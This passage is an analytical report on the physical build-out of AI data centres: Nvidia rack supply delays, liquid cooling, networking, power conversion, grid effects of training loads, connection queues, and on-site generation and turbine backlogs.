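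Suppliers also had to deal with leaking coolant and software bugs, and they added more tests to catch faults before the racks left the factory. They began shipping racks at the end of the first quarter of 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. An analyst quoted by Fudzilla blamed Nvidia for giving its supply chain too little time to prepare. Much of this history rests on anonymous sources, but the reports agree on the causes, and Nvidia's later decisions fit them. In April 2025 it dropped a new board design for the next Blackwell version because of installation problems and went back to the old one, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues*. It later introduced the cable-free tray with Vera Rubin.

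Vera Rubin has gone more smoothly, though not entirely to plan. In June 2026 suppliers expected shipments to pick up from the third quarter (Lee, 2026, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*). In late August they were still waiting for volume production and were relying on orders for Blackwell racks, ordinary servers and custom systems for Google and Amazon (Lee, 2026, *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*).

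Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, which ended in October, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The largest cloud companies got it into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took, as Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

This does not rule out the delay to large shipments that Korean media and Nomura reported in November. Nvidia can sell $20 billion of hardware and still sell less than it had planned. It may also record revenue before the racks are working, because manufacturers that buy its boards still have to build and test the systems.

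Nvidia's next rack, Kyber, looks harder to build. Nvidia designed it to hold 144 of its Rubin Ultra chips, due in 2027. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis reported a delay of more than 12 months, to 2028, according to *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (The News International, 2026). SemiAnalysis blamed the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the trays in place of cables. James (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that Nvidia had also cancelled a stopgap design after customers objected. Nvidia denied any delay and said its plans had not changed, according to Li (2026) in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia can probably still sell Rubin Ultra in its current type of rack, but with fewer chips linked together.

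### From cold plate to outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack turns into heat. The amount of air or water needed to carry it away is:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

A cubic metre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a cubic metre of air for each degree it warms. If the coolant warms by 15 degrees, a 200-kilowatt rack needs about 3 litres of water or 11 cubic metres of air a second. Fans would have to blow that much air through the whole front of the cabinet at around 30 kilometres an hour, and much faster through the narrow gaps between the parts.

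In a Vera Rubin tray, the coolant enters at the back, spreads through a small set of pipes and flows through the cold plates. The plates over the GPUs have channels a tenth of a millimetre apart, so the coolant touches more metal. The warm coolant leaves through a second coupling and flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), where a heat exchanger transfers the heat to the building's water, which carries it outside. The two loops stay separate, so dirt from the building's pipes cannot clog the cold plates.

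There it goes through a dry cooler (a large radiator with fans), a cooling tower, or a chiller (which works like a refrigerator). A dry cooler cannot make water colder than the outside air. Water at 25°C therefore requires a chiller on hot days, but Vera Rubin accepts water at 45°C, which is warmer than the air almost everywhere. Chu and colleagues put the cost of chillers at about $0.5 million per megawatt, compared with $0.2 million for dry coolers or similar towers. For a gigawatt, the difference is $300 million, before any savings on electricity.

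Cooling with warmer water requires a higher flow. Chu and colleagues expect coolant to leave the rack at no more than about 65°C. Water that enters at 45°C can therefore warm by only 20 degrees, compared with 40 degrees for water that enters at 25°C, so the rack needs twice the flow. Most Blackwell operators still design for water at 20 to 30°C, even though the hardware can take it warmer. Chillers let them mix different equipment in one hall and leave a margin if something fails.

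One CDU serves about ten Blackwell racks. Ten Vera Rubin racks produce up to 2.2 megawatts of heat, but the largest in-row CDUs can handle only about 2 megawatts, so operators need more or bigger units. They also need larger pumps, pipes and couplings, which come from another group of suppliers. The cloud company CoreWeave adds a valve to each rack so that software can adjust the racks' coolant flow individually.

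### Why an ordinary hall cannot take the racks

Most data centres provide 12 to 20 kilowatts per rack, according to SemiAnalysis. A hall that supplies one megawatt to a hundred 10-kilowatt racks could power only five Vera Rubin racks, leaving the rest of the floor empty. The hall would also need water pipes, thicker power cables and possibly a stronger floor for those five. A Blackwell rack puts about two tonnes on each square metre it covers, more than many raised floors can carry.

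One workaround is a liquid-to-air unit, sold by suppliers such as Supermicro, which stands beside a rack, cools its water and blows the heat into the room. An operator can install these units quickly, but the hall's air conditioning still has to remove the heat. For Blackwell, Nvidia also offered a version that spread the 72 GPUs over two racks, so that each rack gave off half the heat. It offers no such version of Vera Rubin, although customers can still buy Rubin in eight-GPU servers.

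Nvidia promises that halls built for Blackwell can take Vera Rubin without a new layout, because the racks have the same footprint. But each Vera Rubin rack draws more power, so a hall with 13 megawatts for 100 Blackwell racks can run only about 65 Vera Rubin racks at 200 kilowatts each.

### The network between racks

A large training run needs far more than 72 GPUs, so a second network connects the racks. Each Rubin GPU has two ports of 800 gigabits a second for it. The ports lead to a first layer of switches, which connect to a second layer and often a third. Most switches use half their ports for links downward and half for links upward. With k ports per switch and L layers, the largest possible network is:

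GPUs = 2 × (k ÷ 2)ᴸ

One of Nvidia's switches can offer 72 ports of 1.6 terabits a second. Three layers of these switches can connect up to 93,312 GPUs, which fill 1,296 racks and draw about 260 megawatts. To build a bigger cluster, engineers split each switch into 144 ports of half the speed and connect each GPU to two parallel networks, which raises the limit to 746,496 GPUs.

If every link in the three-layer network is optical and runs at 800 gigabits a second, each GPU needs 12 optical transceivers, and the 93,312 GPUs need 1.1 million. Faster transceivers reduce the number. Over a few metres, companies can instead use copper cables with signal-restoring chips in the plugs. Chu and colleagues expect Meta to use these cables between racks and their nearest switches, and xAI to use them more widely.

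The signal processors inside the fastest transceivers, like the switch chips, now compete with accelerators for N3 wafers, according to Chiam and colleagues. Transceivers also need tiny lasers, usually made from indium phosphide, which only a few companies can produce in volume. One of them, Lumentum, already could not meet demand in late 2025. Buyers now reserve fibre early too. In January 2026 Meta agreed to buy up to $6 billion of fibre-optic cable and related products from Corning.

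Companies can sometimes use older network parts when new ones are late. In February, Chu and colleagues warned that Meta's new switches might arrive too late for its Vera Rubin racks. Meta would then have to use switches with half the capacity, and cables with extra chips to convert between two signal speeds.

Nvidia is also starting to sell switches with co-packaged optics, which convert signals to light right beside the switch chip and replace most separate transceivers. Chu and colleagues calculate that this cuts optics power by about 70 percent but total cluster power by only about 1 percent. Reliability may be the bigger benefit, since some transceiver links are always dropping out in a large cluster. Meta's laboratory tests have been encouraging, but they covered only about 15 switches running for 11 months.

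### Shipping and installation

The parts of a rack cross several borders before final assembly. Most of the logic dies come from Taiwan and most of the HBM from South Korea. TSMC packages them together in Taiwan, and contract manufacturers there and elsewhere build the boards. Manufacturers increasingly assemble racks for American customers in Mexico and the United States. In April 2025 Nvidia announced plans for supercomputer plants in Texas, with Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth.

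One reason is tariffs. American tariff rules on chips and servers have changed repeatedly since early 2025, with broad exemptions for data-centre equipment. A tariff mostly adds cost, but it can also delay deliveries when manufacturers move production to avoid it, because they have to hire and train people at the new plant and set up power and cooling for testing.

The other reason is that racks are awkward to transport. A rack more than two metres tall does not fit upright in the hold of a passenger plane, so it needs a cargo plane. Trays and boards are much easier to fly, and a plant near the customer can assemble them into racks and deliver the racks by road.

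Flying a rack costs less than waiting for it to arrive by sea. Chu and colleagues put the capital cost of a Vera Rubin GPU for a large cloud company at $3.28 an hour over four years, which comes to about $8.3 million for a rack and its share of the network. Each idle day therefore uses up about $5,700 of capital. At an assumed $6 per kilogram, flying a 1.4-tonne rack costs about $8,000, while a sea voyage that takes a month longer would use up $170,000 of capital.

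Flying equipment in is pointless if the site is not ready. A campus can have its GPUs, racks and power equipment and still earn nothing because the cooling loop has not passed its first fill (Bajarin, 2026, *Counting Real AI Capacity*), or because the only crew that can certify the racks is busy elsewhere.

A missing coolant coupling can hold back a rack worth millions. Without it, the manufacturer cannot close the coolant loop to run the burn-in test, and the customer will not accept an untested rack. Switching to another supplier's coupling may take time, because the manufacturer first has to check that it fits, holds the pressure and does not corrode. Bajarin distinguishes between shortages that stop deliveries and those that mainly raise prices. For example, a jump in the price of small capacitors may earn their makers a lot of money without delaying any computing capacity.

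## Carrying power to the chip and smoothing the swings of training

Electricity reaches a gigawatt site at 100,000 volts or more, but the chips run at less than one volt. A GB200 GPU rated at 1,200 watts therefore draws more than 1,200 amps, about 80 times what a 15-amp household circuit can carry. The equipment in between lowers the voltage in steps, and every step turns some of the power into heat.

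### From the substation to the chip

The voltages in this table are typical of the designs described in *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). The losses are this report's assumptions, plausible for good modern equipment.

| Step | Voltage afterwards | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Site substation | 34,500 V AC | 0.5% |
| Transformer near the hall | 480 V AC | 1% |
| Backup supply | 480 V AC | 3% |
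| Switchboards, panels and cables | 480 V AC | 1% |
| Power supply in the rack | 54 V DC | 2.5% |
| Converter in the compute tray | 12 V DC | 2.5% |
| Voltage regulator beside the chip | under 1 V DC | 10% |

The backup supply is usually an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Its batteries take over as soon as the grid fails and last long enough for diesel generators to start. Many of these units continuously convert alternating current (AC) to direct current (DC) and back, so they lose more energy than a transformer.

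With these losses, about 81 of every 100 watts reach the silicon, while roughly 5 are lost before the rack and 14 inside it. PUE counts only the first 5 as overhead, so an operator can have an excellent PUE and still lose a lot of power in the racks.

Some of the power available to a data centre never reaches a rack. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a GB200 cluster in which each main switchboard could supply 3 megawatts. Because racks come in fixed sizes and can go only in certain places, some switchboards were nearly full while others had capacity to spare. This left 5 to 10 percent of the available power unusable. In a gigawatt data centre, the same share would be 50 to 100 megawatts.

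The company raised the cluster's total output by 10 percent by limiting each GPU to 960 watts instead of 1,200 and using the saved power to run more GPUs. It later raised the limit to 1,020 watts, for another 2 percent. Software that lowers the limit only when a switchboard or panel is close to overloading added about 2 percent more. The software has time to react because circuit breakers tolerate a small overload for a while. Most of the gain came from buying extra GPUs, with the memory and packaging they need, so the approach makes sense for a company that is short of power rather than chips.

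### Why designers want 800 volts

Two formulas explain the move to higher voltage:

power = voltage × current, or P = V × I

loss in a conductor = current² × resistance, or I²R

Suppose the copper bars carrying a 600-kilowatt rack's power have a resistance of 0.0001 ohms. At 54 volts, the current is 600,000 ÷ 54, or about 11,100 amps, and the bars lose 11,100² × 0.0001, or about 12.3 kilowatts. At 800 volts, the current is 750 amps and the loss is 56 watts.

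| Rack power | Current at 54 V | Loss | Current at 800 V | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kW | 3,700 A | 1.4 kW | 250 A | 6 W |
| 600 kW | 11,100 A | 12.3 kW | 750 A | 56 W |
| 1,000 kW | 18,500 A | 34.3 kW | 1,250 A | 156 W |

A 200-kilowatt rack, about what a Vera Rubin draws, can run on 54 volts. But at that voltage, tripling the power makes the loss nine times as large unless the designer adds copper. Nvidia estimated that a one-megawatt rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kilograms of copper bars. It also claimed that the bars for a gigawatt data centre could take half a million tons of copper, which is a mistake, since a thousand such racks would need 200 tonnes. There is plenty of copper for that, but the rack has no room for the bars because designers want to fill it with GPUs.

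Designers use some of the gain from higher voltage to make the conductors thinner, so losses fall by less than the table shows. For the wiring between racks, Nvidia finds that the same conductor can carry 85 percent more power at 800 volts DC than at 415 volts AC.

### Who has adopted it

Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are developing the 800-volt design together through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. They published a paper in March 2026 and a draft transformer specification in July, according to Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* reports that more than 80 manufacturers are building equipment for the design, including ABB, Eaton, Schneider Electric and Vertiv.

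Most of this equipment is not yet in data centres. AC is still the default for Nvidia's racks, and Huntington and Tu, in *800 VDC Architecture*, a white paper from Nvidia, lay out a gradual change:

| Where AC becomes 800 V DC | Size of each unit | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| In a power rack beside the compute racks | 660 kW | Production from the third quarter of 2026 |
| At the end of a row | Up to 2 MW | Third quarter of 2027 at the earliest |
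| Outdoors, for a large part of a hall | About 4.8 MW | Conventional transformers first; direct conversion from 34,500 V towards 2029 |

The power rack fits into existing AC halls, but a Vera Rubin rack connected to it still converts the 800 volts down to 54. The full benefit requires racks that use 800 volts inside. Nvidia's planned Kyber rack would convert 800 volts to 12 in one step beside the GPU. A single step takes up 26 percent less area than several smaller ones, according to Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*.

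The change has also become less urgent. In 2025, Nvidia expected one-megawatt racks from 2027. Its current plans include liquid-cooled 54-volt equipment for racks of up to 570 kilowatts, and Kyber may be delayed until 2028.

A hall with 800-volt DC racks throughout doesn't need AC power supplies in those racks, or most of the 480-volt switchboards and panels that feed them. Batteries can connect directly to the DC wiring, so the UPS doesn't have to convert their power back to AC. Solid-state transformers, which use fast electronic switches, could eventually replace the heavy iron-core transformers too. But most solid-state transformers on sale accept only about 15,000 volts, and many large AI sites distribute power at 34,500. Huntington and Tu expect AC and DC to coexist, and other equipment in the building can keep using AC.

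Removing a power conversion is worthwhile at this scale because one percent of a gigawatt is 10 megawatts, enough for about 50 Vera Rubin racks. But the operator then depends on a newer supply chain. Alternating current on an American grid drops to zero 120 times a second, which helps a breaker put out an electric arc. Because direct current never drops to zero, DC halls need special breakers, as well as connectors that cut the power before anyone can unplug them. Manufacturers are still certifying these parts, and Nvidia's engineers have not settled on how to ground the system.

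### Why training makes the load swing

In an ordinary data centre, thousands of servers do unrelated work and are busy at different times, so their total power draw stays nearly constant. During a large training run, the total swings because all the accelerators calculate at the same time and then wait for the network together.

Suppose that 100,000 accelerators each spend half their time at 1,000 watts and half at 400. The standard deviation of each one's power is 300 watts. For N accelerators, the standard deviation of the total is:

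independent work: 300 × √N, or about 95 kilowatts

synchronised work: 300 × N, or 30 megawatts

The synchronised load jumps between 100 and 40 megawatts, perhaps once a second. Engineers can make the dips shallower by letting the accelerators exchange some data while calculating, but most training methods still need a pause at the end of each step. Saving a copy of the model also causes dips.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements of these swings in a large production job on H100 racks. Power fell from near the GPUs' maximum to near idle, and most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second).

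The frequency matters because parts of the grid have natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of them can build up a large oscillation. Long transmission lines tend to oscillate below 1 hertz, and neighbouring generators at 1 to 2.5 hertz. Both ranges overlap with the measured frequencies. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida whose output swung by about 200 megawatts set off oscillations that stopped only when operators disconnected the plant. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, but a gigawatt training site could produce a larger swing.

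Choukse and colleagues also warn that turbine shafts can twist back and forth until the metal cracks. By their figures, these shafts resonate at 7 hertz and above, outside the main range they measured. The danger is plausible, because sharp jumps in power contain some higher frequencies and workloads change, but it is less well supported. Song and colleagues list observed oscillations of 14.7 hertz at a Virginia data centre and about 23 hertz in Texas, though interactions between power converters can cause oscillations without any training run.

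Starting and stopping a job is a separate problem. Power plants can take from one to 90 minutes to adjust their output, according to Nvidia, and some grid operators limit how fast a large load may change. Alberta's limit is 10 megawatts a minute, so if a 100-megawatt job crashes there, the site has to take ten minutes to reduce its demand to zero and uses about 8.3 megawatt-hours doing so.

### Filler work, power floors, capacitors and batteries

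The quickest remedy to deploy is software that gives idle GPUs filler work. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that multiplies matrices whenever a GPU's activity drops and backs off when training resumes. It could hold power at the GPU's maximum and slowed training by less than 5 percent. But it had to check every GPU about once a millisecond, which kept many CPU cores busy, and a crash in Firefly could bring down the training job.

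Newer versions avoid some of this. The operator of the 100-megawatt GB200 cluster runs its filler program continuously. The program measures how long its own instructions take and yields when they slow down, since that means the training job needs the chip. It can draw almost 800 watts per GPU. It removed the training pulses completely and slowed training by less than 3 percent. *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a faster activity signal that Oracle developed for the same purpose.

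Nvidia built a second remedy into the GB200. An operator can set a minimum power for each GPU and limit how quickly its power rises or falls. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 percent of the GPU's rated power, the job used 10.5 percent more energy. Power could still vary by about 20 percent of the rating, because short peaks reach 110 percent. A utility that allows a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts would not accept that. The feature also wears out the hardware, so Nvidia included a counter that tracks its use.

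Storage wastes much less energy, because it charges during the dips and discharges during the peaks. If a rack's power alternates evenly between two levels that are S watts apart, f times a second, the storage it needs is:

energy = S ÷ 4f

Smoothing a 100-kilowatt swing takes about 8 kilojoules of storage at 3 hertz but 125 kilojoules at 0.2 hertz. Each 18.3-kilowatt supply in Nvidia's new power rack stores 1.2 kilojoules, so the twelve supplies that a 200-kilowatt rack might use hold about 14 kilojoules, enough to flatten the fast swings but not the slow ones. Absorbing the crash in Alberta would take 25 million such supplies, though a battery could do it.

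| Remedy | Speed | Main cost | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler software | Milliseconds, with a fast activity signal | Training up to 5% slower | High |
| Power floor and ramp limits in the chip | Very fast, no software delay | Little new hardware, some wear | 10.5% in the simulation |
| Capacitors in the rack | Immediate, but empty within a second | Hardware and rack space | Very low |
| Batteries on site | Fractions of a second, lasting minutes or hours | The most equipment | Low, from charging losses |

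Wasting electricity costs less than wasting computing time. If a job averages 100 megawatts, using 10.5 percent more energy adds about 92,000 megawatt-hours a year, which costs $5.5 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. A 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion to build, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. If the owner spreads that cost over four years, a 5 percent slowdown wastes about $48 million a year.

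Where power is scarce, storage has another advantage over filler work because it lowers the peaks in demand as well as filling the dips. With enough storage, a job that alternates between 100 and 60 megawatts can draw a steady 80, so the same grid connection can support a quarter more equipment.

Choukse and colleagues recommend storage in the racks for the regular swings and power controls in the chips for starting and stopping, with site batteries for even larger clusters. A battery at the edge of the site protects the grid, but the transformers and switchboards inside still have to carry the swings. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) proposes equipment that smooths the swings for the whole site, a product the company sells.

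Nvidia and researchers at Stanford have both moved towards energy storage in or near the rack. Stanford's *EasyRider* (2026) combines a filter with storage and needs no changes to the training software. The prototype handles 10 kilowatts, about a twentieth of the power of a Vera Rubin rack.

### When data centres all leave the grid at once

Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station. They have less experience with a sudden loss of demand, which leaves too much power on the grid and raises its frequency and voltage.

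On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in Virginia. Automatic switches at each end kept trying to put the line back into service, so the voltage in the area dropped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, but about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load disappeared. No utility equipment had disconnected it. The data centres had switched themselves to backup power, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the grid.)

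A battery UPS normally returns its load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many of the data centres were set to stay on backup after three voltage dips in one minute, until someone switched them back by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. Some sites used flywheels and diesel engines instead of batteries, and these usually have to be switched back by hand too.

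The frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz and the voltage to 7 percent above normal, which operators corrected. NERC found that neither had reached a dangerous level, so the Data Center Dynamics headline *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* overstates the danger.

Two years later it happened again on a larger scale. On 22 July 2026 a conductor came loose on another 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia, and about 3,800 megawatts of load moved to backup power (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). That was 22 percent of the load of Dominion, the local utility, and nearly 4 percent of the load of PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states. About 3,000 megawatts of data centre load disconnected first, which raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,100 megawatts to disconnect. PJM restored the balance within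 nine minutes, and the data centres returned to grid power within half an hour.

Each data centre's backup system protected expensive equipment, as its owner intended. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the sites are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early, PJM reported. Larger sites make the problem worse because a gigawatt campus with the same settings in every building could drop out as one block, and four such campuses dropping out together would match the July event.

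Changing a site's settings can fix much of the problem. The site can use its batteries to cover a short dip and then return to the grid at a controlled rate, which engineers call riding through the fault. In July 2026, Texas approved rules that require this (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). Song and colleagues list similar requirements in Alberta, Denmark, the Netherlands and France, but none at PJM, whose territory includes the largest cluster of data centres in the world.

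In July the US energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to file mandatory reliability standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The standards passed their final ballot in October and would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100,000 volts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

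Wharton said in August that the first NERC standards require grid companies to set connection rules and collect data on how data centres react to faults. The standards do not yet set a minimum for riding through a dip, but NERC expects to add one in 2027. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (2026), Alan Cooper, whose company ON.energy supplies power equipment to data centres, argues that firm rules need not slow construction. He points to the first sites built to the Texas standard, which are about to open. Developers elsewhere in the United States who order backup equipment in December 2026 must do so without knowing what the federal minimum will be.

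## Securing a site, a building and a gigawatt of electricity

Between 2022 and 2024, the wait to connect a data centre to the grid in northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, which sells data on data-centre projects. Ohio's largest utility received so many connection requests that it stopped accepting new ones. A data-centre building takes about a year and a half to construct, so a developer who starts the building and the connection process at the same time may finish the building five years before the power arrives.

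### From application to energisation

A developer looks for land near a high-voltage line and then goes through roughly the same steps in most places:

1. In the application, the developer tells the utility where the site is, how much power it needs and when.
2. Engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid. They check whether any line would overload or any voltage would drop too far, including when a line or power station is out of service.
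3. The utility lists the upgrades that the grid needs, and the developer signs a contract and puts up money.
4. Crews build the lines and substations.
5. The grid operator tests the connection and lets the site draw power, often in stages. This is energisation.

The studies depend on one another. Suppose a one-gigawatt site needs a new line only because another gigawatt site is ahead of it in the queue. If the other developer drops out, engineers have to redo the study, and the line may no longer be needed. With hundreds of projects in the queue, a few withdrawals can force engineers to redo many studies.

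Texas publishes the clearest figures on requests for grid connections. By December 2024, large users there, mostly data centres, had asked for 63 gigawatts, and by January 2026 their requests exceeded 230 gigawatts (IEA, 2026). By June the queue had reached 438 gigawatts (Walton, 2026), about five times the Texas grid's record demand of 85 gigawatts.

Many of these data centres will never be built. According to Matthew Boms of the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance in ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, developers could join the queue by filling in a form, and speculators did so without financing or permits. A developer may also apply in several places and build in only one.

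In June 2026 Texas approved a new process for studying projects in batches instead of one at a time. The first group, "Batch Zero", starts from a base of projects that had already completed earlier studies or met other criteria, according to *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) by ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. Developers who do not disclose their owners, finances and water use could lose access to the grid, as Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*.

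The federal regulator, FERC, is pushing other regions to change too. In June it ordered six regional grid operators to respond by 17 August on five areas of reform, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*. Each operator must justify or revise its own rules rather than adopt a single national one. This should mean less litigation, according to Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), but developers will still face different rules in each region.

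Some European waits are as long as Virginia's. Large new users in the crowded parts of the Dutch grid may have to wait until well into the 2030s for a connection. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin for several years, until the regulator allowed connections again in December 2025 for sites that bring their own generation or storage. These are among the most crowded markets, so a site elsewhere may get power much sooner.

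### Making electricity on site

Developers who cannot wait can build a power plant beside the data centre. The waits and costs in this table are rough figures for American buyers in 2025, and both have probably risen since:

| Source | Wait | Cost per kilowatt | Share of fuel energy turned into electricity | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | 5–7 years | $2,000–3,000 | 60% | Slow to get and build |
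| Small turbines based on jet engines | 1.5–3 years | $1,700–2,000 | 40% | Burn the most gas |
| Reciprocating engines | 1–2 years | $1,700–2,000 | 45% | Hundreds of machines to maintain |
| Fuel cells | Months for small orders | $3,000–4,000 | 50–55% | Little experience at large scale |
| Solar with batteries | 1–2 years | about $8,400 for steady power | No fuel | Land and cloudy weeks |
| Existing nuclear plant | Depends on regulators | No new plant | No gas | Few plants available |

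A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam for another turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel than the simpler machines do. At 40 percent efficiency, a gigawatt of steady power takes about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, more than a million average American homes use. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, the fuel costs about $100 million a year more than it would for a combined-cycle plant.

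A year of extra fuel costs about as much as four days of delay. Epoch AI puts the cost of a finished site at $38 billion per gigawatt. Spread over four years, that is about $26 million wasted each day the site has no electricity.

But the gas also has to reach the site, and a pipeline may need its own permits. Cleanview reports that in March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline for Project Jupiter, a site for OpenAI where the plan is to use 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells. Until the AI boom, the supplier's fuel cells mostly powered businesses that needed a few megawatts.

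An off-grid site also needs spare generators, because some machines are always under repair and the plant has to follow swings in the data centre's load. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the necessary overbuild at 30 to 70 percent. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, is near the low end of this range. Its air permit allows up to 620 engines with a total capacity of about 2.58 gigawatts, according to Cleanview's profile, and Epoch AI expects the finished campus to need about 2 gigawatts of facility power.

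The cost of on-site power is harder to estimate. Cleanview reports that an empty building with a power connection usually costs $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt. The chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's Abilene site, put the figure at $19.2 billion including gas plants. The difference is at least $8,200 per kilowatt. Small turbines at $2,000 per kilowatt, with 70 percent extra capacity, would account for only $3,400 of that. Crusoe was also building in a great hurry, and the two figures may not cover the same equipment, so I would not attribute the whole gap to on-site power.

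Solar panels need no gas but take up a lot of land. In a sunny place, panels produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so a steady gigawatt needs at least 4 gigawatts of panels and around 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night. At $1,100 per kilowatt for panels and $250 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, that costs $8.4 billion, and the panels cover roughly 100 square kilometres. The site would still need another source of power in cloudy weeks. In practice, solar power mainly reduces the fuel a gas-powered site burns.

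Existing nuclear plants supply steady power at gigawatt scale. Amazon has a contract for up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. However, the grid loses whatever power the data centre takes, and other plants have to replace it. In December 2025 FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered PJM, which operates the regional grid, to write clearer rules for data centres beside power plants, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*.

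New small reactors are further off. Data-centre companies had conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of small-reactor capacity in 2026, up from 25 at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These agreements can help a reactor company raise money, but the reactors will not be ready to power a site that opens in 2027.

Some sites use on-site power only until the grid connection is ready. The first Colossus site in Memphis started up in September 2024, four months after its first mobile generators arrived, and later secured 300 megawatts from the grid, according to Cleanview's profile.

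The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It doubts that on-site power is always faster at large scale, because buyers are competing for the same turbines. I think that doubt is justified for large turbines, but on-site power can still save years for a developer who already has a place in a turbine maker's queue.

### Turbines and transformers

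In July 2026 GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Its 116-gigawatt backlog consisted of 53 gigawatts of firm orders and 63 gigawatts of reserved production slots (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026).

The company planned to reach a rate of 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, the company will make about 113 gigawatts from mid-2026 to the end of 2030. That is almost exactly the size of the backlog, so the 2031 date reflects production capacity and is not just a sales tactic.

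The other two makers, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, also have large backlogs. Siemens Energy had 69 gigawatts on order in August and Mitsubishi had 35 gigawatts of large turbines, Jaffe (2026) reports. Demand had not weakened by the autumn. GE Vernova's orders for all its products rose 96 percent in the third quarter, to $29.3 billion, according to *GE Vernova* (2026), a German financial news report.

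Crusoe avoided this queue by buying small turbines based on jet engines. It ordered 10 from GE Vernova in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025. Cleanview reports that other developers also turned to small turbines, and that waits for them soon grew too.

Every gigawatt site needs transformers, including sites on the grid that don't need turbines. The substation has several large ones, each weighing a hundred tonnes or more, and hundreds of smaller ones stand near the halls. Manufacturers build the large ones to order from special steel and hand-wound copper, so they cannot quickly raise output. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. The IEA reported waits of up to four years in 2025.

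Power equipment was still scarce in November 2026. In its latest *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA names late grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory as limits on growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency still expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, twice as much as in 2025. It thinks the grids in Texas, northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland cannot support nearly all the projects planned there.

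### Connecting sooner by switching off at the peak

Grid companies build for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, such as very hot afternoons, so most of the grid has spare capacity the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to use less power during the peak hours could connect before anyone builds new lines or power stations.

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load could connect this way. They took nine years of hourly demand for 22 regions, which cover about 95 percent of peak demand in the United States, and added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total went above the region's previous seasonal peak, the new load had to make up the difference:

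cut in each hour = max(0, existing demand + new load − previous peak)

They then raised the new load until the cuts added up to a chosen share of the electricity it could have used in a year:

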